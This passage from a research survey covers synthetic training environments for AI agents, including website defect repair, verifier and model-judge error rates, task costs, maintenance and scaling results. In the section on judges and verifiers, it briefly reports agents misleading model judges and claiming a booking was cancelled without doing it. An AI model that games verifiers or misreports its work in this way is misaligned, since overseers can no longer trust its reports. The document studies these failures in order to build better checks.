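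As first generated, the sites averaged 12.4 defects each, and only 48.6% of their tasks were possible. One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The product list gave the price as $24.99, but the mouse's page showed $34.99. The "add to cart" button changed the page without updating the stored cart, nothing linked to the cart page, and no button could mark an order as placed.

To find such defects, ordinary code checks the links, the database and the connections between them. Four GPT-4 agents then look for problems with layout, content, consistency between pages and the steps of each task. When one agent finds a defect, the others run related checks. For example, if a page is missing, they recheck every task that needs it. The system makes the most important repairs first and rechecks only the parts they affect. Much like SynthAPI's solver, it also searches for a sequence of actions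 that completes each task, but it can use only what appears on the page.

The process took an average of 18 minutes per site. It reduced defects to 3.3 per site and raised the share of tasks that could be completed to 94.8%. Because the same search guided the repairs and measured their success, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues wrote a second search program and measured 92.9% with it. They also replayed a sample of 240 tasks themselves, and 91.7% worked.

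They then trained a very small model, with under 10 million parameters, to choose actions from the elements on a page. They used RL on 350 of the sites and tested the model on three outside benchmarks:

| Training environment | WebArena (180 tasks) | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward only for finishing | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired sites, reward for partial progress too | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

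(MiniWoB++ is a set of short browser tasks.)

Repairing the sites clearly helped on WebShop and MiniWoB++. On WebArena, it added only 2.3 points, which is within the margin of error. Most of the improvement there came with partial rewards. These rewards depend on the stored data, such as whether the right product is in the cart, so a page that only looks correct gets no reward.

The kind of defect mattered more than the number. When Zhang, Cheng and colleagues put individual defects back into repaired sites, the common ones, such as placeholder text, usually did little harm. Missing buttons and unreachable forms were rarer but reduced the model's success most. On synthetic sites held back for testing, the model succeeded 58.7% of the time, but only 38.5% when the researchers had left out the check that tasks were possible. The size of these effects may differ for large language models, which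 can already use websites and might lose less from training on broken ones.

### Human review, programmatic checks and model judges

The website study also compared ways of finding defects, using 1,286 defects that people had labelled by hand:

| Checking method | Reported defects that were real | Real defects found | Possible tasks after repair | Time per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic rules | 96.1% | 39.4% | 53.2% | 0.5 minutes |
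| One language model | 78.4% | 66.7% | 70.4% | 12 minutes |
| Majority vote of five model checks | 83.1% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 35 minutes |
| Rules with four coordinated models | 91.5% | 87.2% | 94.8% | 18 minutes |

Programmatic checks are fast and rarely raise false alarms, but they find only the defects someone thought to define. For example, they can detect broken links but can't easily detect ambiguous instructions. Model-based checks find more defects, but they also report some that don't exist.

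More seriously, model judges tend to accept an agent's work even when it is wrong. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared three judges with the official tests on patches that 35 agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. For a typical agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini accepted about 66% of the patches that failed the tests, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40%. The three judges rejected between 10% and 22% of the patches that passed. Some of the accepted patches were probably correct but failed unfair tests, so these figures may understate the judges' accuracy. But if GPT-6 Sol's rates were accurate and an agent succeeded 5% of the time, as in the worked example, only about 9% of the rewarded attempts would be correct. Stronger agents also misled the judges more easily, so false acceptance could grow as training improves the agent.

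Verifiers that models write as programs tend to err by rejecting correct work. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found this to be the main mistake when coding agents wrote verifiers without seeing a solution. Even their best system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. It did better on τ²-Bench, partly because it specified to the coding agent exactly what evidence the verifier would have and gave the final database priority over the conversation, where an agent can write "your booking is cancelled" without cancelling anything. Similarly, Rajan found that 62% of the tests a model wrote to catch wrong patches also failed the gold patch. Running the known solution is an especially useful check on model-written tests because it exposes these faults immediately.

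People are better at judging whether a request is clear or a requirement is fair, but they find only the errors they look for. *RoboBugBench* (2026) points out that the human reviewers of SWE-bench Verified checked only whether tests would reject valid fixes. Later researchers found that the tests for 77% of the benchmark's tasks accept at least one incorrect patch. Review is also slow. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, about 50 minutes each. After that work, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found incorrect patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

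Combining methods works better than relying on one. *SWE-RM* (2025) reports that adding a model-based verifier to ordinary tests during RL raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by 3 points. In the SWE-Gym audit, models suggested possible errors, running code confirmed or dismissed them, and two of the authors checked a sample without seeing the verdicts. Both agreed with the models on 33 of 45 suspect test conditions. Running an alternative fix for every suspected error is the laborious part, and it may not always be necessary, because Claude's initial ratings matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks and GPT's on 95%. However, Zhang, Xu and colleagues haven't tested whether tasks selected by ratings alone would train a model as well.

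## What environments cost to build, extend and maintain

Laboratories pay hundreds or thousands of dollars for a hand-made task, while a language model can write one for a few cents. The difference in total cost can be much smaller, because faulty tasks waste training compute and someone has to check, integrate and repair the generated tasks.

### What laboratories pay

Most sales of training environments are private, so the best public information on prices comes from interviews. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though in rare cases an especially complex software engineering task can cost $20,000. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter, and two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as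 much as non-exclusive ones.

Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that a simpler website replica often costs about $20,000. Suppliers hire overseas developers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. At $20,000 each, 300 replicas would cost $6 million. A laboratory pays for each replica once and reuses it to train later models.

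These figures are rough. Barber and Denain spoke to nine people and received written answers from nine more, and some of the 18 sell environments. The $300,000 figure comes from a single person. All the figures are selling prices, so they include the supplier's margin, and a high price may reflect exclusivity rather than quality. Part of the money pays for management. One founder said that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work, and a laboratory researcher said it is hard to be sure that contractors aren't just using language models.

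News reports from later in 2026 show investment in the market but reveal little about current unit prices. Bespoke Labs, a start-up that builds simulated firms with code, support tickets, email and Slack threads, raised $40 million, as Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*. In September, Snorkel AI, which supplies training data, raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*.

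### What model-call costs leave out

Synthesising an environment looks far cheaper than building one by hand. The model calls cost about $1.93 for one of InfiniteWeb's websites, and $1.02 for an EnvScaler environment plus $0.06 for each scenario in it. The environments aren't equivalent, though, since a convincing copy of Slack would need far more code than an EnvScaler program.

These amounts also cover only the calls to a language model. Engineers first have to develop the pipeline, which may take months. Failed candidates cost money too, and only 7% of the pull requests that reached SWE-rebench V2's installation stage became working tasks. People may also have to review the results, which took about eight minutes per repository in SWE-smith.

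Somebody then has to store the containers and deliver them to the machines that run the agents. Prime Intellect hosts about 135,000 prebuilt container images itself. A developer who downloaded images from Docker Hub, the usual public source, for a thousand simultaneous attempts would immediately hit its download limits.

Testing whether environments are solvable can use more computing time than training does. Jiang and colleagues had a teacher model attempt 4,662 of LegoEnv's environments eight times each to find out which were solvable, making about 37,000 attempts in total. Their later RL run made about 24,000. They also used the teacher's successful attempts as training data for SFT.

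### The cost of a sound task

A cheap task uses as much compute in training as an expensive one of the same length. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate the cost of one training run per task as

500,000 tokens per attempt × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480

They assumed that a laboratory uses each task in five runs, which brings the total computing cost to $2,400 per task. A laboratory that buys a $100 task to save money therefore risks wasting 24 times that price on computing. For this reason, they predicted that within about a year laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task and rely less on generated tasks and cheap contractors.

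The $2,400 was a forecast, although Barber and Denain cite it as what laboratories were already spending. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated that a typical attempt took about 100,000 tokens, which gives $480 over five runs. They priced tokens at what customers paid to use the model Grok 4, treating this as the income a laboratory gives up when it uses its computers for training. They wrote for Mechanize, a company that sells labour-intensive tasks, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

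The argument is easier to test as a formula. Let *b* be the cost of building a task, *t* the training compute it uses, and *s* the share of tasks that are sound, meaning that an agent can solve them and the verifier scores them correctly. The cost per sound task is

*C* = (*b* + *t*) / *s*

Suppose a hand-made task costs $1,000 to build, 95% of such tasks are sound, and training costs $2,400 per task. Each sound task then costs (1,000 + 2,400) / 0.95, or about $3,580. If a generated task costs almost nothing to build, the cost per sound task is $2,400 divided by the share of generated tasks that are sound. The two costs are equal when that share is about 67%, and hand-made tasks are cheaper when it is lower.

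This assumes that the developer trains on every task, including the faulty ones. Checking first changes the result. Let *f* be the cost of checking one candidate, *k* the share of sound tasks that pass the check, and *u* the share of faulty tasks that also pass. Then

*C* = (*b* + *f* + *q* · *t*) / (*s* · *k*), where *q* = *s* · *k* + (1 − *s*) · *u*

Here *q* is the share of all candidates that go on to training. The table assumes that a check costs $60, which is the price of eight trial attempts under Erdil and colleagues' assumptions. The perfect check makes no mistakes, while the imperfect one passes an illustrative 90% of sound tasks and 20% of faulty ones.

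| Tasks | No check | Perfect check | Imperfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made for $1,000, 95% sound | $3,580 | $3,520 | $3,670 |
| Generated, 67% sound | $3,580 | $2,490 | $2,760 |
| Generated, 50% sound | $4,800 | $2,520 | $3,070 |
| Generated, 20% sound | $12,000 | $2,700 | $4,870 |

With a perfect check, generated tasks are cheaper even when four out of five are faulty, because the developer discards the faulty ones before spending much on them. With the imperfect check, they are cheaper when half are sound but not when only one in five is. The savings therefore depend heavily on the quality of the check, and common checks, such as running the gold patch, miss unfair tests.

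The result also depends on the scale of training. Jiang and colleagues' RL run used 128 GPUs for about 34 hours on 1,516 tasks. That is 2.9 GPU-hours per task, or about $6 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. They made 16 attempts at each task, while Erdil and colleagues' forecast assumes 320 over five runs. Successful attempts by the same model averaged about 20,000 tokens, compared with 500,000 in the forecast. When training costs only $6 per task, avoiding wasted compute does not justify paying $1,000 for a task.

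The formula assigns equal value to all sound tasks, which favours generated ones. Erdil and colleagues argue that cheap tasks are less varied and less informative. The formula also counts a faulty task only as wasted money, although a wrong verifier can reinforce bad behaviour in the model.

Large developers still use cheap tasks. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel, who expect leading laboratories to automate this kind of collection. A laboratory can buy expensive tasks for work that leaves no public record and extract the rest from public sources.

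### Adding a task, a tool or a world

A developer can extend Ana's shop by adding a task, a tool or another world. A new task, such as changing the address on the kettle order, needs a request, some data and a verifier, and doesn't affect the existing tasks. Adding a tool is riskier because it can change which outcomes are correct in existing tasks. If the shop starts to accept gift cards, a refund that used to have one correct destination may now have two, so the developer has to recheck old verifiers. A new world, such as a courier company, needs its own records, tools and rules, and has to exchange information with the shop if tasks are to involve both.

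LegoEnv lowers the cost of adding a task by assembling it from reusable parts. It combines up to six applications with a public dataset, the actions the agent has to take, and a business rule the agent has to find. For example, the agent might be told to pay the month's invoices, while a policy document in another application requires approval for anything above $10,000. Replacing the rule or one of the actions produces a new task with the same applications.

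Jiang and colleagues generated 10,000 random combinations, but only 13–14% met basic requirements, such as having a tool for every action and an application that could hold the rule's text. They therefore had agents derive 1,394 combinations from published automation templates and business procedures, then edit these to make 3,400 more. A language model turned the combinations into environments, 97% of which passed the automatic checks on their verifiers.

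LegoEnv can also extend or correct a shared application when a task needs something the application lacks. In a trial with 15 applications, a repair agent made 188 of 203 unbuildable environments buildable without breaking any of the 90 that could already be built. An agent also connected four new applications without human help, and in a second round 12 out of 14 passed the checks.

The main test was AutomationBench, a set of 600 business workflows that involve several simulated applications. Supervised fine-tuning on LegoEnv's trajectories raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 16.0% to 32.0%. Reinforcement learning raised a stronger model's score from 37.6% to 40.3%, a gain that could be due to chance.

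Jiang and colleagues also trained the weaker model separately on 2,229 trajectories from each of several pipelines, with the same teacher. On AutomationBench, the model scored 29.5% after training on LegoEnv's trajectories, 21.5% with Agent World Model's and 16.8% with EnvScaler's. AutomationBench suits LegoEnv, since 44.5% of the benchmark's tasks also keep the governing rule somewhere in the environment instead of in the request. But LegoEnv also led on MCP-Mark, with 72.4% against 63.8% for the next best pipelines.

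A language model can invent reusable parts, but parts from real sources seem to work better. When a model invented the data that LegoEnv normally takes from public datasets, the AutomationBench score fell from 30.3% to 28.0%. When it invented the actions, the score fell to 27.3%. Each figure comes from one training run.

*CompoWorld* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gets more use out of each new world by combining it with the others. Coding agents built 448 services, such as email, calendars and databases, with 10,130 tools in total. Every service stores its records in fixed formats and replies in the same way, so any five can appear in one task. The number of possible sets is

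448! / (5! · 443!) ≈ 1.47 × 10¹¹

A 449th service would add about 1.66 billion sets. Most of these sets wouldn't support a sensible task, so the number of useful ones is far lower.

CompoWorld writes each task by planning a route through the five services. The route returns to at least one of them, and each step needs information from the one before. In one example, the agent prepares a community meetup. It reads the plan in an email and checks the weather forecast. If snow is due, it has to move the event online, update the calendar and invite the volunteers to an online meeting. A coding agent must solve each task itself, and the verifier must accept its solution.

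Some tools, such as those that depend on outside services, are hard to imitate in code. CompoWorld uses a language model to simulate these tools, so a new service can keep its full set of functions. Simulated tools make up 7.1% of the total. About 10% of training examples use at least one of them and may contain errors from the simulation.

SFT on 3,000 trajectories followed by RL on 1,000 tasks raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on eight benchmarks by 9.17 points. RL contributed only 1.2 of those points. On AutomationBench, the score rose from 10.3% to 32.3%. In a separate trial with SFT alone, training on 1,000 trajectories from combined services gave 33.3%, compared with 12.8% for the same number from single services. The combined tasks were also more complex, so variety may not be the only reason for the difference.

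*Skill2Env* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, adds environments built from "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts that people publish for agents to use. The team downloaded more than 47,000 skills and kept about 3,000 that served a clear purpose and could run in its containers. It turned these into 2,963 tasks.

A skill explains how to do something, such as extract text from documents, but doesn't include a difficult problem. Skill2Env therefore has 100 patterns for making tasks harder, such as splitting the necessary facts between several files, or supplying conflicting records and a rule for deciding which to trust. A language model picks patterns that suit the skill, writes a plan for the task, and uses the plan to make the files, instructions and verifier. SFT on 1,500 trajectories from these tasks raised the same Qwen model's average on seven benchmarks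 from 36.6% to 45.0%.

### Shared task formats

Collections of tasks from different teams often don't work together, because each team has its own way of starting containers, running the agent and scoring the result. Connecting a collection to a training system can therefore take a lot of engineering, even when the tasks are free.

Prime Intellect's interface separates the tasks from the program that runs the agent and from the machines that run the containers. Each coding task supplies a few standard functions that prepare the starting state, save the agent's changes, score them, apply the known fix, and check that the fix gets a full score. A developer can switch to another agent program without rewriting the tasks, or run the same validation on a new collection of tasks.

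Someone still has to write the connection code for each collection. Prime Intellect kept every collection's original scoring method so that scores would still mean the same thing. For SWE-rebench V2, this took about 3,600 lines of code just to read the test logs of different programming languages.

Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen suppliers and requires them to use particular container frameworks in most fields. The requirement should make it cheaper to add or replace a supplier.

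LegoEnv uses a shared format at a smaller scale, for the rules inside its applications and verifiers. Every condition has the form

⟨*e*, *φ*, *κ*⟩

where *e* is a type of record, *φ* is a filter on those records, and *κ* is how many must match. In the shop, the cancellation tool could require at least one order with the given number and the status "pending". The verifier could require exactly zero lamp orders with the status "cancelled". One program evaluates both conditions, so developers don't need to write separate checking code for every task.

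### Keeping environments working

Prime Intellect's validation showed that an environment can stop working even if nobody edits it. A stored container preserves the right versions of most software, but a test can still break if it contacts a website or reads today's date. The company regularly updates its containers and cleaned collections, so maintenance continues after the first release.

Copies of commercial products can become outdated when the originals change. If Slack moves a menu, the copy still runs, but agents trained in it learn the old layout. A one-time purchase may not include updates, and fresh material can be difficult to get. Kourabi and Patel report that Google has tightened its limits on automated collection from products such as Gmail, which makes them harder to copy. They also describe most suppliers as start-ups with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers.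 If one closes, its customers may have to maintain the environments themselves.

Tasks also become too easy as models improve, and a developer can then discard them or make them harder. Skill2Env has a model attempt each task, and if the score is above 0.7, another agent studies the attempt and revises the task. The agent might add conflicting evidence or remove a shortcut that the model found.

Over two rounds of revision on 500 tasks, the share of attempts with full marks fell from 48.4% to 24.8% and then 15.4%, while the average number of agent turns rose from 26 to 39. Scores could also have fallen because a revision introduced a fault, although an agent checks for this. The better evidence is that the harder tasks improved training. With 500 trajectories from each stage, the trained model's average on seven benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 42.5% after one round, but only to 42.9% after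 two.

Repair is the largest unsolved problem in maintaining thousands of generated programs, since no team can read them all. LegoEnv shows how agents can do some of the repair. In its main round, the teacher failed every attempt at 28.4% of the environments. A diagnosis agent attributed 52% of these cases to the verifier, usually because it required something that was in neither the request nor the rule. The agent attributed another 23% to faulty data or tools, and judged the remaining 25% sound but too hard for the teacher. After repairs, the share of environments the teacher could solve rose from 71.6% to 88.3%.

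The 997 repairs had 33 causes, almost all of them ambiguous types of check or mistakes in the instructions to the model that built the environments. Correcting one of these causes prevents the same fault in every later environment, whereas the author of a separately written program would have to find and fix it again. Repaired tasks also made up more than a third of the tasks in the RL run. Where the teacher had found repaired and original tasks similarly difficult, the scores of the model being trained improved on both.

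Agents can't yet repair every faulty environment. In a trial on 100 environments that the teacher had never solved, a diagnosis agent repaired 68. Of these, 51 passed a review, and the teacher then solved 44. If the 100 resembled the main collection, about a quarter probably needed no repair, but many faulty ones still remained.

CompoWorld acknowledges that automatic tests can't cover all the rules and unusual cases of real services. It reports checking some services by hand, but judges the collection mainly by whether training on it improves a model, which is a weak way to find individual faults. A service that issues refunds to the wrong card could go unnoticed as long as the model's average score kept rising.

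## Scenario coverage and the value of more worlds, tools and tasks

A pipeline that builds a world for a dollar or two can produce thousands of them, but an agent trained in them won't necessarily practise many kinds of situation. A thousand simulated shops may sell different goods and still share the same database tables, tools and rule about pending orders.

### Counting distinct environments

Environments about unrelated subjects can also require the same steps. *EnvSched* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of reassigning a consultant and moving a patient to another hospital bed. In both, the agent looks up the records, checks that the change is allowed, replaces one link with another and checks whatever depends on it.

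He and colleagues count environments by structure. They give each one a signature that records its tools, its data fields, the effect of each action and the form of the verifier, and count environments with the same signature as one. Replacing Ana's kettle with a bicycle leaves the signature unchanged, while adding a tool for gift cards changes it. In mathematics and coding, 2,048 generated environments reduced to 256 distinct ones. The ratio was also eight to one in the other three domains, so it may partly reflect how many candidates the team chose to generate.

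Most pipelines compare descriptions instead. Agent World Model, for example, rejects a new scenario if the numerical representation of its text has a similarity above 0.85 to that of an existing scenario, and Wang and colleagues also cap common categories such as online shops. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, other pipelines track tool categories and which calls occur together. Comparing text takes little compute, but it would probably treat the consultant and the hospital bed as different.

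He et al. tested several rules for deciding whether two tasks are distinct. Three people judged whether the tasks in each of 500 pairs required materially different skills or patterns of tool use. A rule based on text similarity matched the majority judgement on 80.4% of pairs, and a rule based on the types of tool call in a reference solution matched it on 87.2%. Counting every task as distinct matched it on only 68.0%.

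### Comparing benchmarks with real jobs

A varied collection of tasks can still miss most of the work that people do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with a US government database of 1,016 occupations. GPT-5 assigned each task to areas of work and to skills, such as getting information or coordinating with others. Human annotators checked 90 of the assignments, and agreement was about 90%.

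Coverage in this study is the share of categories with at least one task. The percentages for areas of work are all multiples of 1/23, so they appear to be shares of 23 broad job families.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Areas of work covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 12,251 | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| AppWorld | 732 | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| WebArena | 812 | 39.1% | 43.9% |
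| GDPval, a test of general digital work | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| All 43 benchmarks | 72,342 | 56.5% | 85.4% |

(For large benchmarks, the researchers mapped a sample of tasks, usually 300, and stopped when more tasks added little coverage.)

WebShop has over fifty times as many tasks as GDPval but covers only two job families, compared with GDPval's eleven. Across all the benchmarks, tasks are concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but management makes up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%. They suspect that developers favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify.

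This measure of coverage is generous, because one simplified task is enough to count a whole job family as covered. The study looked only at tests, but the largest training collections described in earlier sections come from code repositories, so training probably has a similar bias.

### How seed material limits a generator

The variety of tasks a generator can produce is limited by the material it starts with. *DIVE* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem called topic collapse, in which a language model keeps returning to common, generic subjects. For example, a model asked for a medical task may write about medicine in general and never about a particular drug.

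DIVE counters this with three separate pools. The first holds 373 working tools, some general and the rest for finance, biology, medicine and academic research. The second holds specific names, such as those of drugs and companies, with about 5,000 from each of four sources. The third holds example questions that show different forms a task can take. For each new task, the pipeline randomly draws one name, 15 to 50 tools and a few examples. It runs the tools before writing the question, so the answer is known to be obtainable.

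Training on DIVE's tasks raised Qwen3-8B's scores by an average of 22 points on nine outside benchmarks. In a controlled comparison, Chen and colleagues found that increasing the variety of tools improved transfer more than increasing the number of tasks, even with a quarter of the data. But these tasks are questions to answer from evidence, so the result may not carry over to tasks that change records.

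Pipelines also narrow their seeds deliberately. Agent World Model rejects scenarios that mainly display content, such as news sites, in favour of apps that create and change records. SynthAPI, built by Szot and colleagues at Apple, uses eight hand-picked categories, including shopping, music and finance. Its instructions to the model exclude account management and anything involving a second app, and specify actions rather than questions. Running either pipeline for longer would produce more apps but wouldn't fill these gaps.

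### SynthAPI: how to divide a fixed number of tasks

Szot and colleagues built SynthAPI to find out what a developer should vary when the number of training tasks is fixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, invents an app, lists everything a user could do in it, and then writes the data structures and a set of Python tools. The 64 apps have 10,472 tools, with a median of 144 per app, compared with an average of about 19 per environment in EnvScaler.

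To make a task, the pipeline picks a few of the app's functions, and the model writes an instruction, a verifier, starting data and the solver program described earlier. Developers can set four quantities:

| Control | What it sets | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Number of apps | Add a courier company with its own tools and records |
| *T* | Tasks per app | Ask for a new delivery address as well as a cancellation |
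| *S* | Starting databases per instruction | Repeat the cancellation request with different orders on file |
| *D* | Batches of data in each database | Add orders and products that have nothing to do with the request |

The total number of tasks is *N* = *A* · *T* · *S*. Raising *D* makes each task harder without adding tasks.

The team generated 458,752 tasks, had GLM-5.2 attempt each one up to four times, and kept the first successful trajectory. They then trained 849 models on different selections of these trajectories, using Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Most of the analysis uses AppWorld and four new SynthAPI apps as tests. Scores run from 0, the untrained model's level, to 1, the best result of any model in the study.

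With 64 to 512 tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model did best when all the tasks came from eight apps. From 4,096 tasks onwards, spreading them over 64 apps was clearly better. Spreading a small collection over 64 apps leaves the model only a few tasks in each, but adding more tasks from the same eight apps eventually brings little further improvement. The eight apps could still have supplied new material, since even 1,024 tasks per app used a median of only 51% of the tools.

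Starting data followed a similar pattern. One database per instruction was best up to 512 tasks, two from there to 4,096, and four beyond that. In a large collection, repeating Ana's request with new order histories therefore helped more than writing new requests. Adding irrelevant records also helped most in large collections.

### The SynthAPI formula

Szot and colleagues summarise these results in a formula for the predicted score:

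*P* = *σ*(*c*₀ + *c*_A · log₂(*A* · *S* · *D*)) · *σ*(*b*₀ + *b*_T · log₂ *T*)^*ν*

The function *σ* converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The left-hand factor is a ceiling that rises with more apps, more databases per instruction and more irrelevant data. The right-hand factor is the share of that ceiling the model reaches, and this share rises with the number of tasks per app. The other symbols are constants fitted separately for each model size.

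For the 9-billion-parameter model, the fitted values are *c*₀ = −0.25, *c*_A = 0.236, *b*₀ = −0.41, *b*_T = 0.495 and *ν* = 1.46. With 512 tasks from eight apps, one database per instruction and two batches of data, *A* · *S* · *D* is 16 and *T* is 64. The ceiling is then 0.67, the model reaches 90% of it, and the predicted score is 0.60. Spreading the same tasks over 64 apps raises the ceiling to 0.80, but with only eight tasks per app the model reaches 65% of it and scores 0.52. The same calculation for 4,096 tasks reverses the order:

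| Total tasks | Predicted score with 8 apps | Predicted score with 64 apps |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 4,096 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

To test the formula, the researchers fitted it without the quarter of runs that used the most computing power, then predicted the results of those runs. Some of the excluded runs used 16 times as much computing power as any run in the fit. The average error was 0.0285 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.1706 for a formula that used only the number of tasks.

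The formula is better for prediction than for explanation. It multiplies *A*, *S* and *D* together, which probably oversimplifies, because it means that doubling the number of apps has the same effect on the ceiling as doubling the irrelevant data. The constants also vary greatly between models, with *ν*, for example, at 20 for the smallest and 0.05 for the largest.

The team also compared two recipes with 32,768 tasks each. One used 32 apps with 1,024 tasks per app, one database per instruction and two batches of data. The other used 64 apps with 128 instructions each, and four databases and four batches per instruction. The table gives success rates on AppWorld's larger test set.

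| Model size | Untrained | 32 apps, many instructions | 64 apps, varied data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 14.7% | 38.4% | 45.0% |
| 9 billion | 26.4% | 53.0% | 56.2% |
| 27 billion | 61.5% | 73.8% | 74.1% |

The more varied recipe also scored higher on the three other tests at every model size, by 1.2 to 7.0 points. But either recipe produced most of the improvement on AppWorld, and the choice between them made little difference for the largest model. On ASTRA-Bench, which tests requests that depend on a user's personal data, the largest model scored slightly lower after training on either recipe than it did without training.

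All 849 models were trained with SFT because running RL for every combination would have cost too much, so the best division for RL could be different. The formula has been fitted to only one pipeline, although a smaller experiment with SimSAT's simulated apps gave a similar result. In that experiment, training on 32 apps generally worked less well than training on eight or 16 when there were up to 512 tasks, but better than training on 16 when there were 1,024. Every SynthAPI task stays within one app and involves no conversation with a customer. Szot and colleagues also note that the invented data lacks material such as long email chains.

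### Worlds, structures, tasks and attempts in reinforcement learning

He and colleagues studied the same kind of choice in RL. They varied the number of environments, tasks, and attempts at each task in a given environment. They also measured new worlds, such as another code repository, app or website, separately from new structures within the same world.

To isolate the effect of the number of environments, they varied it from 8 to 256 while keeping 10,240 tasks and eight attempts per task. Every run used 256,000 pairings of a task with an environment and 1,000 updates to the model. Adding environments therefore reduced the pairings per environment from 32,000 to 1,000.

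They measured failure as *L* = −log(success rate) and fitted

*L*(*D*) = *K* · *D*^(−*α*) + *L*_∞

where *D* is the number of environments, tasks or attempts. *L*_∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data of that kind, and *K* sets the size of the part that more data can remove. The exponent *α* sets how fast that part shrinks. Each doubling multiplies it by 2^(−*α*).

| What developers double | Exponent *α* | Share of the removable loss that disappears |
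|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 0.44 | 26% |
| Structures | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.24–0.27 | 15–17% |
| Attempts per task | about 0.11 | 7% |
| Content only, with the structure unchanged | 0.07 | 5% |

Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time and a shortage of worlds adds 0.50 to its loss. Doubling the worlds cuts that part to 0.37 and raises the success rate to about 34%. If the same 0.50 came from a shortage of tasks, doubling the tasks would raise success to just under 33%. If it came from a shortage of attempts, doubling the attempts would raise success to 31%.

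Success rates also show the value of new worlds directly, without the formula. With 64 coding environments in total, agents trained on eight variants of each of eight repositories solved 26.1% of tasks from unfamiliar repositories, compared with 18.0% for agents trained on 64 variants of one repository. The same change raised success from 28.1% to 36.5% on apps, and using four websites instead of one raised it from 24.0% to 31.3% on web tasks. The benefit shrank quickly, though, and going from four repositories to eight added less than a percentage point.

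These experiments used Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, with smaller checks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The exponent was highest for environments, then tasks, then attempts, in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and domain. He and colleagues claim only this order, not the exact values, and warn that the order may not hold for frontier models. The exponent for environments is the least certain, because it comes from at most 11 repositories, eight apps and four websites.

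The team's generators could produce only 384 structures, combining four ways of interacting, four families of tools, three result formats and eight kinds of data or error behaviour (4 × 4 × 3 × 8). Adding more structures would require someone to design a new kind of variation.

He and colleagues found that extra tasks hardly help when there are few environments, whereas Szot and colleagues found that small collections of tasks do best with few apps. The two results are compatible because He and colleagues' main comparison of environments used 10,240 tasks, well above the 4,096 at which 64 apps began to give the best results in SynthAPI.

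### How much synthetic data is worth

He and colleagues also estimated how much real data a synthetic example replaces. They treat *D*_r real and *D*_s synthetic examples as equivalent to

*D*_r + *κ* · *D*_s

real ones, where *κ* is a discount between 0 and 1. For environments from Agent World Model, *κ* was 0.71 when half the collection was synthetic, so 100 real and 100 synthetic environments were worth about 171 real ones. The discount was 0.51 to 0.57 for three ways of generating tasks and 0.31 to 0.42 for three ways of generating trajectories.

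Too much synthetic data gave worse results than real data alone. The team defined the critical ratio as the ratio of synthetic to real data at which success was 5% lower. It was about 9.4 synthetic environments per real environment, 3.4 synthetic tasks per real task, and 1.4 synthetic trajectories per real trajectory. They attribute the difference to the fact that an interpreter runs a synthetic environment's code at every step and exposes some errors, while a trajectory that a model samples from itself has no such outside check.

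The order is plausible, but there are reasons to be cautious about the numbers, which all come from mathematics and coding tasks with one 8-billion-parameter model. That domain has a single world, a Python tool server, so the ratio of 9.4 applies to variants of that server, and a developer can't use it to work out how many invented shops could replace a real one. The "real" baseline also seems to be partly synthetic, since the paper describes the domain's training problems as synthetic and its 256 environments as the distinct outputs of generators. For tasks, the paper says success drops below the baseline at a ratio of 4.0, but also reports that it is already 5% below the baseline at 3.4.

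A collection beyond the critical ratio can still be useful when real environments are scarce. EnvScaler and several other pipelines improved models using only synthetic environments.

### What to add next

Agents learn the most from doubling the number of worlds, but He and colleagues advise developers to spend a synthesis budget on tasks because tasks are much cheaper. A synthetic environment cost $4.10 and a task cost $0.18, a 23-fold difference, while the exponents for structures and tasks did not clearly differ.

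That advice depends on what the developer already has, because an exponent describes the effect of doubling. Consider two collections, both with 100 structural variants of a shop:

| Existing collection | Cost of doubling the variants | Cost of doubling the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 variants, 500 tasks | $410 | $90 |
| 100 variants, 5,000 tasks | $410 | $900 |

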